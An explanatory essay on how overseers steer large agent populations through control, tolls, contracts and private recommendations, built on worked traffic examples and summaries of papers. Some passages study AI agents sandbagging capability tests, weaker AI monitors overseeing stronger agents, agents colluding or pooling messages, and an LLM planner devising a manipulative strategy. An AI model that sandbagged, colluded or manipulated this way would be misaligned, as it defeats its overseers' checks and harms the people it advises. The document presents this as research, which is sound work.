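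A planner still learning how agents move may predict a safe distribution and get an unsafe one, so the method adds a margin. If the true distribution can differ from the prediction by at most d, and h changes by at most L for each unit of difference, the planner accepts only policies whose predicted distribution satisfies h(m) ≥ C + L × d. For example, if at least 10% of the vehicles must stay in the suburbs and the prediction could be wrong by three percentage points, the planner aims for at least 13%. As data accumulate, d and the margin shrink. To enforce the condition, the algorithm adds a multiple of the logarithm of the remaining slack to the reward. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the predicted distribution approaches the limit.

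Jusup and colleagues tested the method in a simulation built from vehicle trajectories recorded in Shenzhen in 2016. A controller repositioned idle vehicles every fifteen minutes during a three-hour evening peak to match demand while keeping the fleet spread out. They measured spread by entropy, which is highest when vehicles are distributed evenly, and required the fleet to keep at least 85% of the maximum. Demand itself had 67%. The fleet matched demand well without the requirement, but its entropy fell below 85%. Adding the requirement kept entropy at or above that level throughout and sent more vehicles to residential areas in the northwest and northeast. The learned policy took 80 simulated days to converge to the one computed with full knowledge of how vehicles move.

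The guarantee holds with high probability if the fleet starts within the limit, some policy can keep it there, and the estimate of d is sound. It covers only what h measures, so a fleet can have high entropy overall while one small district has no vehicles.

### Populations that cooperate only in part

Many populations lie between the two models. Laurière lists populations in which some agents cooperate and the rest do not, and others in which agents cooperate within their group while the groups compete. Researchers have used models of the first kind to study the overuse of shared resources.

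Suppose a planner directs half the drivers on the two roads and the other half are selfish. Having the obedient half toss coins gave an average cost of about 0.81. If the planner instead sends them all down the wide road, the selfish drivers take the narrow one, m is ½, and the average cost is the optimal 0.75. But each obedient driver then has a cost of 1, while each selfish driver has a cost of 0.5, so anyone who leaves the scheme halves their cost. A planner who directs only a fifth of the drivers can still bring the average down to 0.84.

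Suppose the drivers are divided among K equal groups, such as competing delivery firms, and each group minimises the average cost of its own members. Each group then counts only the delay that its drivers cause one another, which is 1/K of the external cost. Drivers fill the narrow road until m + m/K = 1, so m = K/(K + 1). The average cost is 0.75 with one group, 0.78 with two and 0.92 with ten, and it approaches 1 as the groups become small. The result is the same if drivers act alone but each gives the harm to others a weight of 1/K, so even a weight of one half achieves almost nine tenths of the possible saving.

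Full control requires every agent to follow the planner's policy, and a shared goal does not ensure that. Garrido-Merchán points out that when all agents have the same payoff, a central planner faces a single decision process, but agents that learn independently do not. Agents may all want a common message format, for example, but if two formats are equally good, half the population may still choose each one. Self-interested agents may also gain by departing from the plan. At the two-road optimum, a driver on the wide road saves almost 0.5 by switching. An overseer who cannot give orders can only try to make the optimum an equilibrium, for example with a toll equal to the external cost.

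## Steering by incentives: prices, rewards and penalties applied to all

Suppose that an overseer charges each driver on the narrow road a toll p, counted in units of travel time. The narrow road then costs m + p and the wide road still costs 1, so drivers keep switching until m = 1 − p. Putting that share into the average travel time, m² − m + 1, gives

1 − p + p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.5. With this toll, half the drivers take each road and the average travel time is 0.75. Nobody gains by switching, because the narrow road costs 0.5 in time and 0.5 in toll. The toll equals the external cost at the social optimum, but it doesn't have to be exact, since a toll of 0.4 or 0.6 still brings the average down to 0.76.

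The drivers don't benefit yet, because each still has a total cost of 1 and the saving of 0.25 per driver goes to the overseer as revenue. If the overseer divides the revenue equally among all drivers, whichever road they took, everyone's net cost falls to 0.75 and nobody's choice changes. Paying 0.5 to each driver on the wide road would produce the same split, but the overseer would then spend an average of 0.25 per driver across both roads instead of collecting it.

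### Choosing a rule with the reaction in mind

The overseer is solving one problem inside another. Each possible rule θ leads the population to an equilibrium, and the overseer looks for the rule with the best result:

maximise G(θ, m) over θ, where m is an equilibrium of the game under θ.

Here G measures how much the overseer likes the outcome. A game in which a leader moves first and anticipates the followers' response is a *Stackelberg game*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who introduced such games in 1934. If the followers form a very large population, it is a *Stackelberg mean-field game*.

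*Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty* (Xiang and Shi, 2026) studies a leader that announces in advance how it will respond to what each follower does. The motivating examples are tax rules, pay for ride-hailing drivers and carbon taxes. Xiang and Shi note that when there are many similar followers, the leader sets general rules and prices instead of tailoring a scheme to each one. The leader also faces an unpredictable disturbance, so it chooses its strategy for the worst case, as if an opponent controlled the disturbance.

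The overseer in this set-up need not care about the followers. Suppose drivers choose between two equal roads with travel times m and 1 − m, where m is the share of drivers on the first road. Without a toll, they split evenly and the average travel time is 0.5, the lowest possible. To maximize revenue, an owner of the first road charges a toll of 0.5. Only a quarter of the drivers then use that road, and the average travel time rises to 0.625.

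An overseer can also remove a bad equilibrium by promising a payment. In the earlier example, agents choose between an old message format that costs 0.5 and a new one that costs 1 − 0.9m, and they may all get stuck on the old one. Suppose the overseer promises each user of the new format a payment of 0.6 − 0.9m, or nothing once that amount falls below zero. The new format then costs at most 0.4 after the payment, so everyone adopts it and the overseer pays nothing. But agents must believe the promise, and the overseer needs enough money to keep it if adoption stalls.

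### Paying for effort nobody sees

A toll gate detects the action being charged for, but an employer or a platform may see only results, which also depend on luck. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, and contract theory addresses it by tying pay to results.

Suppose that effort a costs the agent a²/2 and produces a result equal to a plus luck. If the contract pays s per unit of result, the agent chooses a = s, because the expected contribution of luck doesn't depend on effort. The overseer can therefore set the effort through s without observing it. But luck also makes the agent's pay uncertain, so an agent that dislikes risk may refuse the contract unless the overseer adds a fixed sum.

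A large population helps when the luck is common noise, such as bad weather that lowers everyone's results. The overseer can pay each agent s for every unit by which its result exceeds the population average. The shared luck cancels, and the incentive remains because one agent's effort hardly moves the average. Elie, Mastrolia and Possamaï (2019) and Carmona and Wang (2021) studied contracts with large populations of self-interested agents. In *Three connected problems*, Djete (2024) explains that this case is easier because a single deviating agent's effect on the contract vanishes as the population grows.

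Djete studies cooperating agents, for whom the advantage disappears because they can all deviate together. Under the contract just described, with s = 1, a selfish agent chooses an effort of 1, which costs it 0.5. If all the agents agree to do nothing, the average falls along with their results, so everyone's pay stays the same and each agent saves 0.5. Payments to a cooperating group must therefore fall when the group's output falls. Djete proves that as the group grows, the search for the best contract becomes a mean-field control problem, whose solution gives nearly optimal contracts for a large finite group.

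Offering selfish agents a collective bonus is the opposite mistake. If a thousand agents equally share a bonus of 1 per unit of total output, an agent that produces one more unit receives only 0.001 but does all the extra work. Selfish drivers would likewise ignore a charge that depended only on m and fell equally on everyone. To steer self-interested agents, the overseer must measure something that depends on what each agent does and attach a payment to it. It can do both without learning who the agent is, as at a toll gate.

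### Differentiating through the equilibrium

A formula gives the equilibrium in the two-road example, but in most games finding it takes many steps of computation, and the overseer may have thousands of numbers to set. In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) calculate how the equilibrium shifts when each of those numbers changes slightly.

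In the toll example, suppose that m moves halfway towards 1 − p at each step. The sensitivity of m to the toll starts at 0, then goes to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, approaching −1. Raising the toll by 0.01 therefore eventually moves about 1% of all drivers off the narrow road. At a toll of 0.2, m settles at 0.8, where the average travel time rises by 2m − 1 = 0.6 per unit of m, so raising the toll lowers the average by 0.6 per unit of toll. Raising the toll by a quarter of that rate, and recalculating the rate each time m settles, takes the toll to 0.35, then 0.425, then 0.4625, and on towards 0.5.

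Corecco and colleagues' algorithm, AMID, finds the equilibrium by online mirror descent, which gradually shifts probability towards better actions. A forward pass runs this for several hundred steps. A backward pass then goes through the steps in reverse to compute how each parameter affects the overseer's objective. An optimiser adjusts the parameters, and the cycle repeats. Standard software stores every intermediate result, whereas AMID stores only the sequence of policies and recomputes the rest. In a test with a 25-round auction, one backward pass needed 826 mebibytes of memory instead of 16,960, in about the same time. With 50 rounds, the standard method did not run on a single H100 chip, while AMID needed 1,076 mebibytes.

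This analysis assumes an infinite population, so the overseer needs to know how well the rule will work in a finite one. Corecco and colleagues prove that if rewards, movements and the overseer's objective vary smoothly with the population distribution, the overseer's result with N agents falls short of the predicted one by at most order 1/√N. The same rate bounds how much an agent could gain by deviating.

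Auctions do not meet the smoothness condition, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loss into a win. Bidders' outcomes also depend on each other, since one bidder's win is another's loss. The 1/√N rate still holds as long as the goods do not run out exactly at a bid level that nobody uses, and adding a little randomness to the bids prevents this. In the worst case, however, the constant multiplying the rate grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

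In the simplest auction experiment, bidders had valuations spread evenly over 100 levels, and the auctioneer had enough goods for 80% of the bidders, to be sold over four rounds. A neural network with about 200,000 parameters used the distribution of bids and the remaining stock to set how much to sell in each round and what the winners paid. In other versions, valuations changed over time or bidders re-entered after winning. AMID earned more revenue than either a first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid, or any of three search methods that do not use gradients. With about 100 bidders, simulated revenue was already very close to the mean-field prediction. In a separate first-price test, 999 bidders followed the mean-field equilibrium while a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the remaining bidder, but the algorithm found no better policy.

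The improvement over first-price auctions was much smaller when the rules could not respond to the bids. Current data on the population therefore seem very valuable to the auctioneer, even when they don't identify any bidder.

AMID's derivative applies to the equilibrium that mirror descent reaches from its starting point. If the game has several equilibria, the real population may settle in a different one, a possibility that Corecco and colleagues set aside.

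### Steering agents that are still learning

AMID needs a model of the game and agents that have reached equilibrium. Widmer, Huang and He (2025) need neither in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*. They note that the contract papers by Elie and colleagues and by Carmona and Wang assume a known model and agents that always respond optimally.

The population plays the same game for T rounds. At the start of each round, the overseer chooses a rule that sets a nonnegative payment for every state and action, depending on the population distribution. The agents then choose their policies, play and receive their payments. Afterwards, the overseer observes the population distribution, the path of one randomly chosen agent, and noisy readings of that agent's rewards from the game itself.

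The agents must have *no adaptive regret*, meaning that over any stretch of consecutive rounds, the gap between what an agent earned and what the best single policy for that stretch would have earned must grow more slowly than T. Online gradient descent, a simple method that repeatedly moves the policy a little in the direction that would have earned more, keeps this gap to about order √T. The condition covers every stretch because the overseer changes its payments along the way, and an agent with a good overall record might still respond slowly to a late change.

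The payment rule is easiest to understand when the game has no rewards of its own and the overseer knows which distribution it wants. The overseer then pays agents more for choosing underused options. If the target is an even split between two roads and 80% of the agents are on the narrow one, each agent on the wide road receives 0.6 and the others receive nothing. The payment falls to 0.2 when 60% are on the narrow road, and to zero at the target. The further the population is from the target, the more agents forgo by not choosing underused options, so no-regret agents must approach the target in the long run.

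An overseer that does not know how actions move agents between states cannot tell which distributions are possible. Widmer and colleagues therefore use a policy as the target instead, and pay agents according to how closely the population follows it in each state. The overseer keeps a set of models that are consistent with the paths seen so far. It picks the model from this set and the policy that give the best predicted outcome, then steers the agents towards that policy. If the prediction was too optimistic, the new paths help to correct the model. The overseer reconsiders its target only when the number of times it has observed some action in some state at some step has doubled. The number of changes therefore grows only with the logarithm of T, which gives the agents time to adjust to each new target.

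If the agents' adaptive regret over T rounds is of order √T, the overseer's total shortfall from the best common policy is at most of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the agents reach equilibrium in every round, the bound on the total shortfall is of order √T, and halving the bound on the average takes four times as many rounds. In both cases, the bound on total payments is of the same order as the bound on the total shortfall, so the average payment also tends to zero.

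When the game has rewards of its own, the payments usually cannot fall to zero over time. On the two roads, drivers on the wide road lose time in every round, and the overseer has to compensate them each time. Widmer and colleagues measure their payments against a baseline that raises the reward for every action to the same maximum, and prove that the excess over this baseline grows more slowly than T. But the baseline is expensive. If a driver's reward is 1 minus the travel time, then at the even split it pays 0.5 to each driver on the narrow road and 1 to each driver on the wide one. That averages 0.75 per driver, three times the 0.25 needed to pay 0.5 only to drivers on the wide road. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

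The proofs also require that the crowd not affect how an agent moves between states, though it may affect the agent's reward. This excludes epidemics, for example, because an agent's chance of infection depends on how many others are infected.

### Agents of unknown preferences and abilities

Corecco et al. and Widmer et al. both assume that all agents have the same reward function and available actions. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops a theory for AI agents whose reward functions and available actions differ in ways the overseer cannot see. An agent's *type* consists of its preferences, its feasible actions and its information. The overseer can test or question the agent, then set rewards or permissions based on the result.

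A capable agent can fail a test on purpose (*sandbagging*), but an incapable agent cannot pass one. Given this asymmetry, Bergemann and colleagues prove a *revelation principle*, which states that the overseer can reach any outcome achievable in their framework with a scheme under which agents report their types honestly and then follow the overseer's recommendations. The rewards must also deter agents from lying about their type and then disobeying the recommendation.

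The theory can treat "preferences" as shorthand for coherent behaviour, so it does not depend on what goes on inside the agent. An agent may underperform because it has worked out that a high score brings restrictions. If training removes only the misconduct it detects, selection can produce similar behaviour in an agent that does not understand this.

In the main example, the correct action θ lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent sees it. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The overseer's loss is the squared distance between θ and the agent's action, and the overseer can only cap that action. For an agent that can take any action and has a known bias of 0.25, the best cap is 1 − b = 0.75, which lowers the expected loss from 0.0625 without a cap to 0.042.

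Now suppose the agents' abilities differ. If the more capable agents are less biased, the best cap rises with ability, so no agent gains by hiding its ability and testing works as well as full knowledge. If the more capable agents are more biased, testing is useless, and the overseer cannot do better than a single cap for everyone. For example, an agent that can go no higher than 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1 needs no cap below 0.8, while an agent with no such limit and a bias of 0.4 should have a cap of 0.6. The second agent would fail the test on purpose to get the first one's cap.

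A uniform rule can also be best when every agent can take every action but their biases differ. As long as no bias is too large, a single cap is at least as good as any menu of permissions, and the best cap is 1 − √(average of b²), where b is an agent's bias. If half the agents have no bias and half have a bias of 0.4, the cap is 0.72 and the average loss falls from 0.08 to 0.044. An overseer of a large population of agents that act separately would therefore need to know only the average squared bias to set this cap, not any individual agent's bias.

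Agents may also know things about one another. Bergemann and colleagues show that an overseer can then implement any behaviour the agents are capable of, if each type holds different beliefs about the others and rewards can be as large as necessary. The overseer scores each agent on how well the beliefs associated with its reported type predict the other agents' reports, and honest reporting gives the highest expected score. Large rewards are less of an obstacle for AI agents than for people, because a training reward need not cost money. But the overseer must know what each type believes. Honest reporting is also only one possible equilibrium, and Bergemann and colleagues leave deterring collusion to later work.

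The overseer may prefer to delegate control to a weaker AI monitor that can detect a stronger agent's bias. The monitor might only approve or reject the agent, or it might limit the agent's actions or set its rewards. More power lets the monitor correct the agent more precisely, but towards the monitor's own preferences. If the monitor has a bias of 0.1 and the agent has a bias of either 0.3 or zero, the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues imply that the power to approve or reject is best for the overseer when the probability of a biased agent is below about 9%. Limits on actions are best between 9% and 12%, and control over rewards is best above 12%.

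### What the reward leaves out

A reward can depend only on what the overseer measures. Bergemann and colleagues compare this limit to an *incomplete contract*, which leaves out some of the circumstances that matter. If the overseer measures both the action and the circumstances exactly, it can reach the best outcome, and if it measures neither, incentives are useless. Between these extremes, even the best available rule can leave welfare below that of the best outcome.

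Suppose the narrow road costs 0.5 + m on wet days, which lowers the best toll on those days from 0.5 to 0.25. If half the days are wet and the overseer has to charge the same toll every day, the best toll is 0.375, which achieves 90% of the saving from separate tolls. A toll equal to the current share m would achieve all of it, even if the overseer knew nothing about the weather, because the external cost is m on both wet and dry days.

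The gap is larger when agents can avoid the measurement without changing the behaviour that matters. Suppose drivers can bypass the toll gate by a detour that costs them 0.3 and rejoins the narrow road beyond it. With a toll of 0.5, 70% of drivers use the narrow road, all of them take the detour, and each driver's cost is 1 again. The toll raises no revenue for the overseer to return, so it achieves nothing. A toll just under 0.3 would have cut the average travel time to about 0.79. Djete describes a related problem with agents that have several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Strong incentives draw effort towards the measurable tasks, so weaker incentives are often better.

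One response is to let the agents' own behaviour keep correcting the price. Bergemann and colleagues describe their model as static, but a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem calls their theory an excellent foundation for adding such feedback. The blog's author has helped to develop electricity markets of this kind, in which devices such as water heaters submit bids and the market recalculates the price every few minutes. In a year-long trial on the Olympic Peninsula with more than a hundred households, those on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17%. The post adds that someone also needs the authority to change the market's rules when conditions change.

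A price that adjusts every few minutes suits harm that builds up gradually, like an overloaded power line. It is too slow to stop a break-in that takes seconds, and a fine does not deter an agent that expects to gain more than it could pay. For such actions, the overseer needs a prohibition, which Bergemann and colleagues represent as a reward of minus infinity, and a way to enforce it before the action takes effect.

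## Steering by information: announcements and private recommendations

An overseer that can't pay agents or forbid actions may still be able to influence what they do by choosing what they learn, which economists call *information design*. This requires the overseer to know something the agents don't. For example, a traffic app receives reports of an accident before most drivers reach it, and whoever runs an evaluation of AI agents knows the grading criteria.

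Suppose that on half of all days an accident raises the travel time on the narrow road from m to m + 2. The wide road's travel time is still 1, and only the overseer knows whether there has been an accident. If the overseer stays silent, the narrow road has an expected travel time of m + 1, so everyone takes the wide road and the average travel time is 1. If the overseer tells everyone the truth, all the drivers take the narrow road on clear days, which raises its travel time to 1. On accident days they all take the wide road, where the travel time is also 1.

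A vaguer announcement does no better. If it leaves everyone believing that the probability of an accident is μ, the narrow road has an expected cost of m + 2μ. Drivers join the road until this cost reaches 1, or stay off it if 2μ already exceeds 1, so the average cost is 1 whatever the overseer announces.

Now suppose the overseer sends each driver a private recommendation. On clear days, it sends "narrow" to a random half of the drivers and "wide" to the rest. On accident days, it sends "wide" to everyone. If the drivers comply, the average cost is 0.75 on clear days and 1 on accident days, or 0.875 overall, which is the lowest that a planner with full control could achieve.

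The drivers follow their recommendations because each one favors the road with the lower expected cost. A driver who receives "narrow" knows that the narrow road is clear and expects it to cost 0.5, compared with 1 for the wide road. Everyone receives "wide" on accident days but only half do on clear days, so the probability of an accident given this message is 2/3. The narrow road then has an expected cost of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is higher than the wide road's cost of 1.

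### Obedience and correlated equilibrium

A *public signal* is one message that every agent receives, whereas a private recommendation may differ from agent to agent. Recommendations work only if they satisfy the *obedience condition*, which requires that following the advice be each agent's best choice, given what the advice reveals and that the others follow theirs. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021), in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, state the condition for a continuum of agents. For any recommended action a and any alternative b,

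E[ m_a × c_a(m, θ) ] ≤ E[ m_a × c_b(m, θ) ].

Here θ denotes the circumstances only the overseer knows, m_a is the share of agents that receive recommendation a, and c_a is the cost of action a. The factor m_a appears because an agent is more likely to receive a message on days when many agents receive it. For the message "wide", the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 1.125, 1.5 times as large.

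Without hidden circumstances, behaviour that satisfies this condition is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Koessler and colleagues prove that the version with a continuum of agents is the limit of the finite one as each agent's weight shrinks to zero. *Correlated equilibria and mean field games* (2020) gives a similar result for agents that act repeatedly. A mediator draws a path for the population distribution, then draws an independent private recommendation for each agent to match it. The most that any one agent can gain by disobeying tends to zero as the number of agents grows.

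A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is weaker than a correlated equilibrium. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) describes it as requiring an agent to decide whether to delegate its choices to the mediator before seeing the recommendation. The two concepts can differ when there are more than two actions. With two roads they coincide, because a driver who commits to one road in advance departs from the advice only when the mediator recommends the other. Garrido-Merchán warns that agents trained against one another with no-regret methods reach only the coarse version, though people often credit them with reaching the stronger one.

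When each option's cost rises with its use, recommendations can lower costs only if agents are uncertain about the circumstances. Koessler and colleagues prove that without this uncertainty, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of ordinary equilibria, all with the same costs. Therefore, no system of recommendations can lower the average cost below 1 in the original two-road example.

The accident variant approaches this limit as accidents become rare. Let p be the probability of an accident and s the share of drivers that the overseer sends to the narrow road on clear days. A driver who disobeys the message "wide" saves 1 − s if the road is clear and loses 1 if it is not, so obedience requires

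(1 − p)(1 − s)² ≤ p.

When accidents happen on 10% of days, the overseer has to let at least two thirds of the drivers onto the clear road, but it achieves almost nine tenths of the possible saving. When accidents happen on 1% of days, it has to let 90% of the drivers on and achieves just over a third of the possible saving.

The result does not cover agents that gain from making the same choice. In the earlier example with two message formats, publicly announcing that everyone should adopt the new one is enough if agents expect one another to follow the announcement.

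### Results for road networks

Much of this research builds on *Bayesian persuasion*, a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which a sender decides how to inform a rational receiver. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, by Das, Kamenica and Mirka, applies it to routing. In the paper's first example, one road has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on roadworks, and the other has a cost of 1/3 + 2s when a share s of the drivers use it. When there are roadworks and drivers know about them, a third of the drivers take the second road, but the average cost would be lowest if only a sixth did. Every public signal leaves the average cost at 0.5. Private recommendations that send a sixth of the drivers to the second road during roadworks satisfy obedience, meaning that drivers do best by following them, and reduce the average cost to 17/36, or about 0.47,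 the lowest possible.

Their other example has two outer routes and a free bridge between them, which lets drivers use the congestible parts of both routes. The average cost is 2 under any public signal. A planner would keep everyone off the bridge, lowering the average to about 1.69, but many drivers would disobey that advice. The best recommendations that drivers would follow lower the average to 1.90, about 30% of the way to the optimum.

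Often an overseer can reach only part of the population. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (Zhu and Savla, 2020) studies a population in which a fixed share of agents receive messages and the rest choose from general experience. Zhu and Savla find that public signals can make the average travel time worse if too many agents receive them. In the accident variant, if the overseer tells the truth to a share v of the drivers, all the informed drivers take the narrow road on clear days and the others stay on the wide one. The average travel time across all drivers is 0.92 when v is 0.2 and 0.875 when v is 0.5, but it rises back to 1 when everyone is informed.

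Private recommendations avoid this problem. An app with 80% of the drivers can send "narrow" to five eighths of its users on clear days, so that half the population still takes that road. For networks of parallel roads, Zhu and Savla prove that the lowest achievable average travel time never rises as participation grows, as long as the overseer adjusts its recommendations to the number of participants. Their proof covers policies that always split the drivers the same way in the same circumstances. On two roads whose travel times increase linearly with traffic, no private policy does better than the best policy of this kind.

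Truthful disclosure to half the drivers is as efficient as private recommendations to all of them, but less fair. The informed half have an average cost of 0.75, and the uninformed half gain nothing. With private recommendations, everyone has the same expected cost of 0.875, though on any clear day half the drivers have twice the cost of the others.

### When knowing more makes drivers worse off

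In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can increase everyone's travel time. In *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues ask whether drivers can end up worse off by learning about an existing road.

In their example, drivers can take a direct road or go through a midpoint, with two roads to the midpoint and two onward from it. One of the roads to the midpoint is quick. A group with 1 unit of traffic uses it, while a larger group, with 3.25 units, does not know about it. Every driver has a travel time of 2.5. When the larger group learns about the quick road, 1.5 units of its traffic move there. The smaller group then switches to the direct road, which most of the larger group still uses. Travel time rises to 2.75 for everyone, including the newly informed drivers.

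Acemoglu and colleagues identify exactly which networks prevent this paradox, whatever the travel times. The network must consist of one or more sections in a row, and within each section every route must include a stretch of road that no other route uses. Two parallel roads qualify, but few real networks do. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) shows that the paradox cannot occur in ring-shaped networks either. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that unequal knowledge of the roads does not raise the highest possible price of anarchy, which limits the paradox's effect.

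These results concern which roads drivers know about, not the conditions on those roads. But they show that an overseer cannot assume that more knowledge helps even the agents who receive it.

### When agents compare messages

Private recommendations stop working if the recipients share them. If all the drivers in the accident variant pool their messages, they can tell when the narrow road is clear, because half the messages recommend it. They then all take it, and the average cost returns to 1.

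If drivers share their messages only in small groups, part of the gain from private recommendations remains. When they compare in pairs, three quarters of them learn on clear days that the road is clear, and the average cost is 0.906, which preserves three quarters of the gain. In groups of five, 97% learn this and about an eighth of the gain remains. An overseer that expects drivers to compare in pairs can compensate by sending "narrow" to only 29% of them, since half of all pairs then include someone who receives it. It can't compensate if all drivers share their messages with one another.

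Each agent has a reason to share messages, because seeing more of them helps it choose and passing on its own barely affects its trip, since one more driver adds little traffic. Das and colleagues consider passengers who check the route on several phones. They expect this to be a minor problem because most miles are driven alone, and an app could use location data to send everyone in a car the same message. AI agents can compare far more messages than the passengers in a car can, and those in the July 2026 incident had a shared message board.

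A rival source of information has a similar effect. If one app gives the socially optimal recommendations and another reports the full truth, a single driver who switches to the second lowers her expected cost from 0.875 to 0.75. If everyone switches, each driver's expected cost rises to 1. Das and colleagues suggest that a stable set of companies might avoid this outcome, because they deal with one another repeatedly and new competitors would struggle to gather enough traffic data.

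### False messages and self-interested advisers

The calculations so far assume that agents know the overseer's rule and that the overseer follows it. Agents that can check afterwards whether an accident happened can also estimate the rule from experience.

Suppose the overseer sends the messages "clear" and "accident" instead of recommending a road, and sends "accident" to half the drivers on clear days. A third of the "accident" messages are then false. Drivers who have worked this out still obey, because with half the drivers on the narrow road on clear days, "accident" is worth obeying if it is true at least a third of the time.

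If accidents occur on only 10% of days and the overseer still sends false "accident" messages to half the drivers on clear days, the message is true 18% of the time. Because it is so often false, about 38% of the drivers who receive it take the narrow road anyway, even on days with an accident. The rule that lets two thirds of the drivers onto the clear road would have kept everyone away from the accidents, at a lower average cost.

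Agents may obey an adviser that isn't serving them. Suppose again that accidents happen on half of all days, and that the adviser wants to keep the narrow road free for paying clients, who make up 10% of the drivers. It tells the clients when the narrow road is clear and tells everyone else to take the wide road every day. An ordinary driver who ignored this advice would face an expected cost of ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 2 = 1.05, so she obeys. Her cost is 1 every day, as it would be with no adviser, while the clients' cost is 0.1 on clear days. The population's average cost falls slightly, to 0.955, so an auditor who looked only at the average would see an improvement.

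### Steering a herd of buyers

An adviser can also exploit how agents learn from one another. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, studies agents who decide one after another, for example whether to buy a car that is either good or bad. Each buyer sees what earlier buyers did and receives a private message that is correct with probability q, the message's *precision*. A planner chooses the precision for each buyer without knowing whether the car is good. It cannot suppress or falsify messages, and it must show everyone the precision it chose.

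The public belief b, the probability that the car is good given what everyone has seen, summarises the history. A buyer acts on her message if its precision q is at least as large as both b and 1 − b, and otherwise follows the public belief. Suppose b starts at 0.5 and every message has a precision of 0.7. If the first two buyers buy, b rises to 0.7 and then to 0.84. The third buyer then buys even if her own message is negative, so others learn nothing from her purchase, b stays at 0.84, and everyone after her buys too. Economists call this an *information cascade*. With these numbers, the herd settles on the wrong action about 15% of the time.

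An altruistic planner wants buyers to choose correctly, but pays for any precision above the baseline. If it considers only the present buyer, it pays for a perfect message when the public belief is uncertain and otherwise pays nothing. Arghal and colleagues prove that a planner who also considers later buyers pays at intermediate beliefs too, but only for just enough precision that the buyer still acts on her message. At b = 0.84, for example, it might raise the precision from 0.7 to 0.84 so that later buyers can still learn from her decision. It stops paying only when the belief is even stronger.

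A biased planner wants everyone to buy, whether or not the car is good. When the belief that the car is good is very low, the planner gives up. When it is slightly higher, the planner may pay for precise messages in the hope of a positive one. When the belief is favourable but not yet secure, the planner makes the messages less precise. Suppose the first buyer has bought, so b is 0.7. By lowering the precision to just under 0.7, at almost no cost, the planner makes the next message too weak to change anyone's mind. Everyone buys from then on, although there is a 30% chance that the car is bad. The planner does this without lying or knowing anything the buyers don't.

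Arghal and colleagues also simulated the model with a large language model (LLM), LG AI Research's EXAONE Deep 32B, as buyer, planner and message writer. The LLM buyers reacted too little to messages that confirmed their beliefs and too much to messages that contradicted them, so cascades needed a stronger public belief to start. The LLM planner chose precisions within 10% of the theoretical optimum at most beliefs. When the car was bad, biased planners reduced buyers' welfare by 40 to 50% compared with no steering, in both theory and simulation. The theoretically optimal policy worked less well on the LLM buyers than the LLM planner's own policy did.

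The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorems that a planner can do this much harm without deceiving anyone. In the theory, the least precise message is a coin toss, but the planner's instructions describe a low-precision message about a good car as one that will probably suggest not buying. The planner may therefore have taken low precision to mean misleading rather than vague. The instructions also told the planner its objective, its costs and that buyers watch one another, so the results show that the model could work out a manipulative strategy, but not that it would look for one unprompted.

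## Steering from aggregate measurements alone

An overseer rarely knows in advance how strongly agents will react to a toll or a message, but it can often measure how the population as a whole responds, adjust, and measure again. The adjustments it can make depend on how much it observes.

### Totals, events and identities

Suppose a road authority sees only the total number of cars on the narrow road, for example from aerial photographs. It can change things that affect every driver, such as the speed limit or the traffic news on the radio, but it can't charge the drivers who use the road because it doesn't know who they are.

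A toll gate can record each passing car as an *anonymous event*, without identifying the driver. The authority can then charge for each trip, inspect a car as it passes, or close the barrier once enough cars have gone through. But it can't limit how many trips each driver makes or ban a particular driver, because it can't tell whether ten trips were made by ten drivers or by one.

If the gate reads number plates, the authority can identify individual drivers. It can then give each one a quota, charge more for the tenth trip than for the first, or send a fine afterwards. It can also connect events that look harmless on their own. These powers are weaker if agents can change identity easily, as a program can by restarting under a new name.

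An overseer can also examine a small sample of agents closely. If about half the agents in the population take some action, the share measured in a random sample of n agents has a typical error of 1/(2√n). With a sample of 2,500, the error is one percentage point, almost regardless of the population's size.

### A toll that corrects itself

Suppose that one unit of toll matters as much to drivers as s units of travel time, and the overseer doesn't know s. If a share m of drivers take the narrow road and the toll is p, taking that road is as bad for them as a travel time of m + sp. The share is therefore m = 1 − sp, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. An even split requires a toll of 1/(2s). If the overseer guesses that s is 1 and charges 0.5, but s is actually 0.5, three quarters of the drivers will still take the narrow road.

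Instead of guessing, the overseer can count the cars every day and raise the toll by k times the excess over one half:

p_{t+1} = p_t + k (m_t − ½).

Since m = 1 − sp, the excess then follows

m_{t+1} − ½ = (1 − ks)(m_t − ½).

The excess shrinks to zero whenever ks is between 0 and 2. With k = ½ and s = ½, it falls by a quarter each day while the toll climbs towards 1. Keeping k at ½ and raising s to 2 brings the population to the target in one day. With s = 5, ks is 2.5, which is too high, and the toll alternates forever between 0, which fills the narrow road, and 0.25, which empties it.

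The overseer therefore needs to know only an upper limit on s. If s cannot exceed 4, any positive k below ½ will work. If a higher toll attracted drivers, perhaps because they took it as a sign of a better road, s would be negative and the rule would make the excess grow.

Now suppose that each count arrives a day late. Writing e for the excess, the rule becomes

e_{t+1} = e_t − ks × e_{t−1}.

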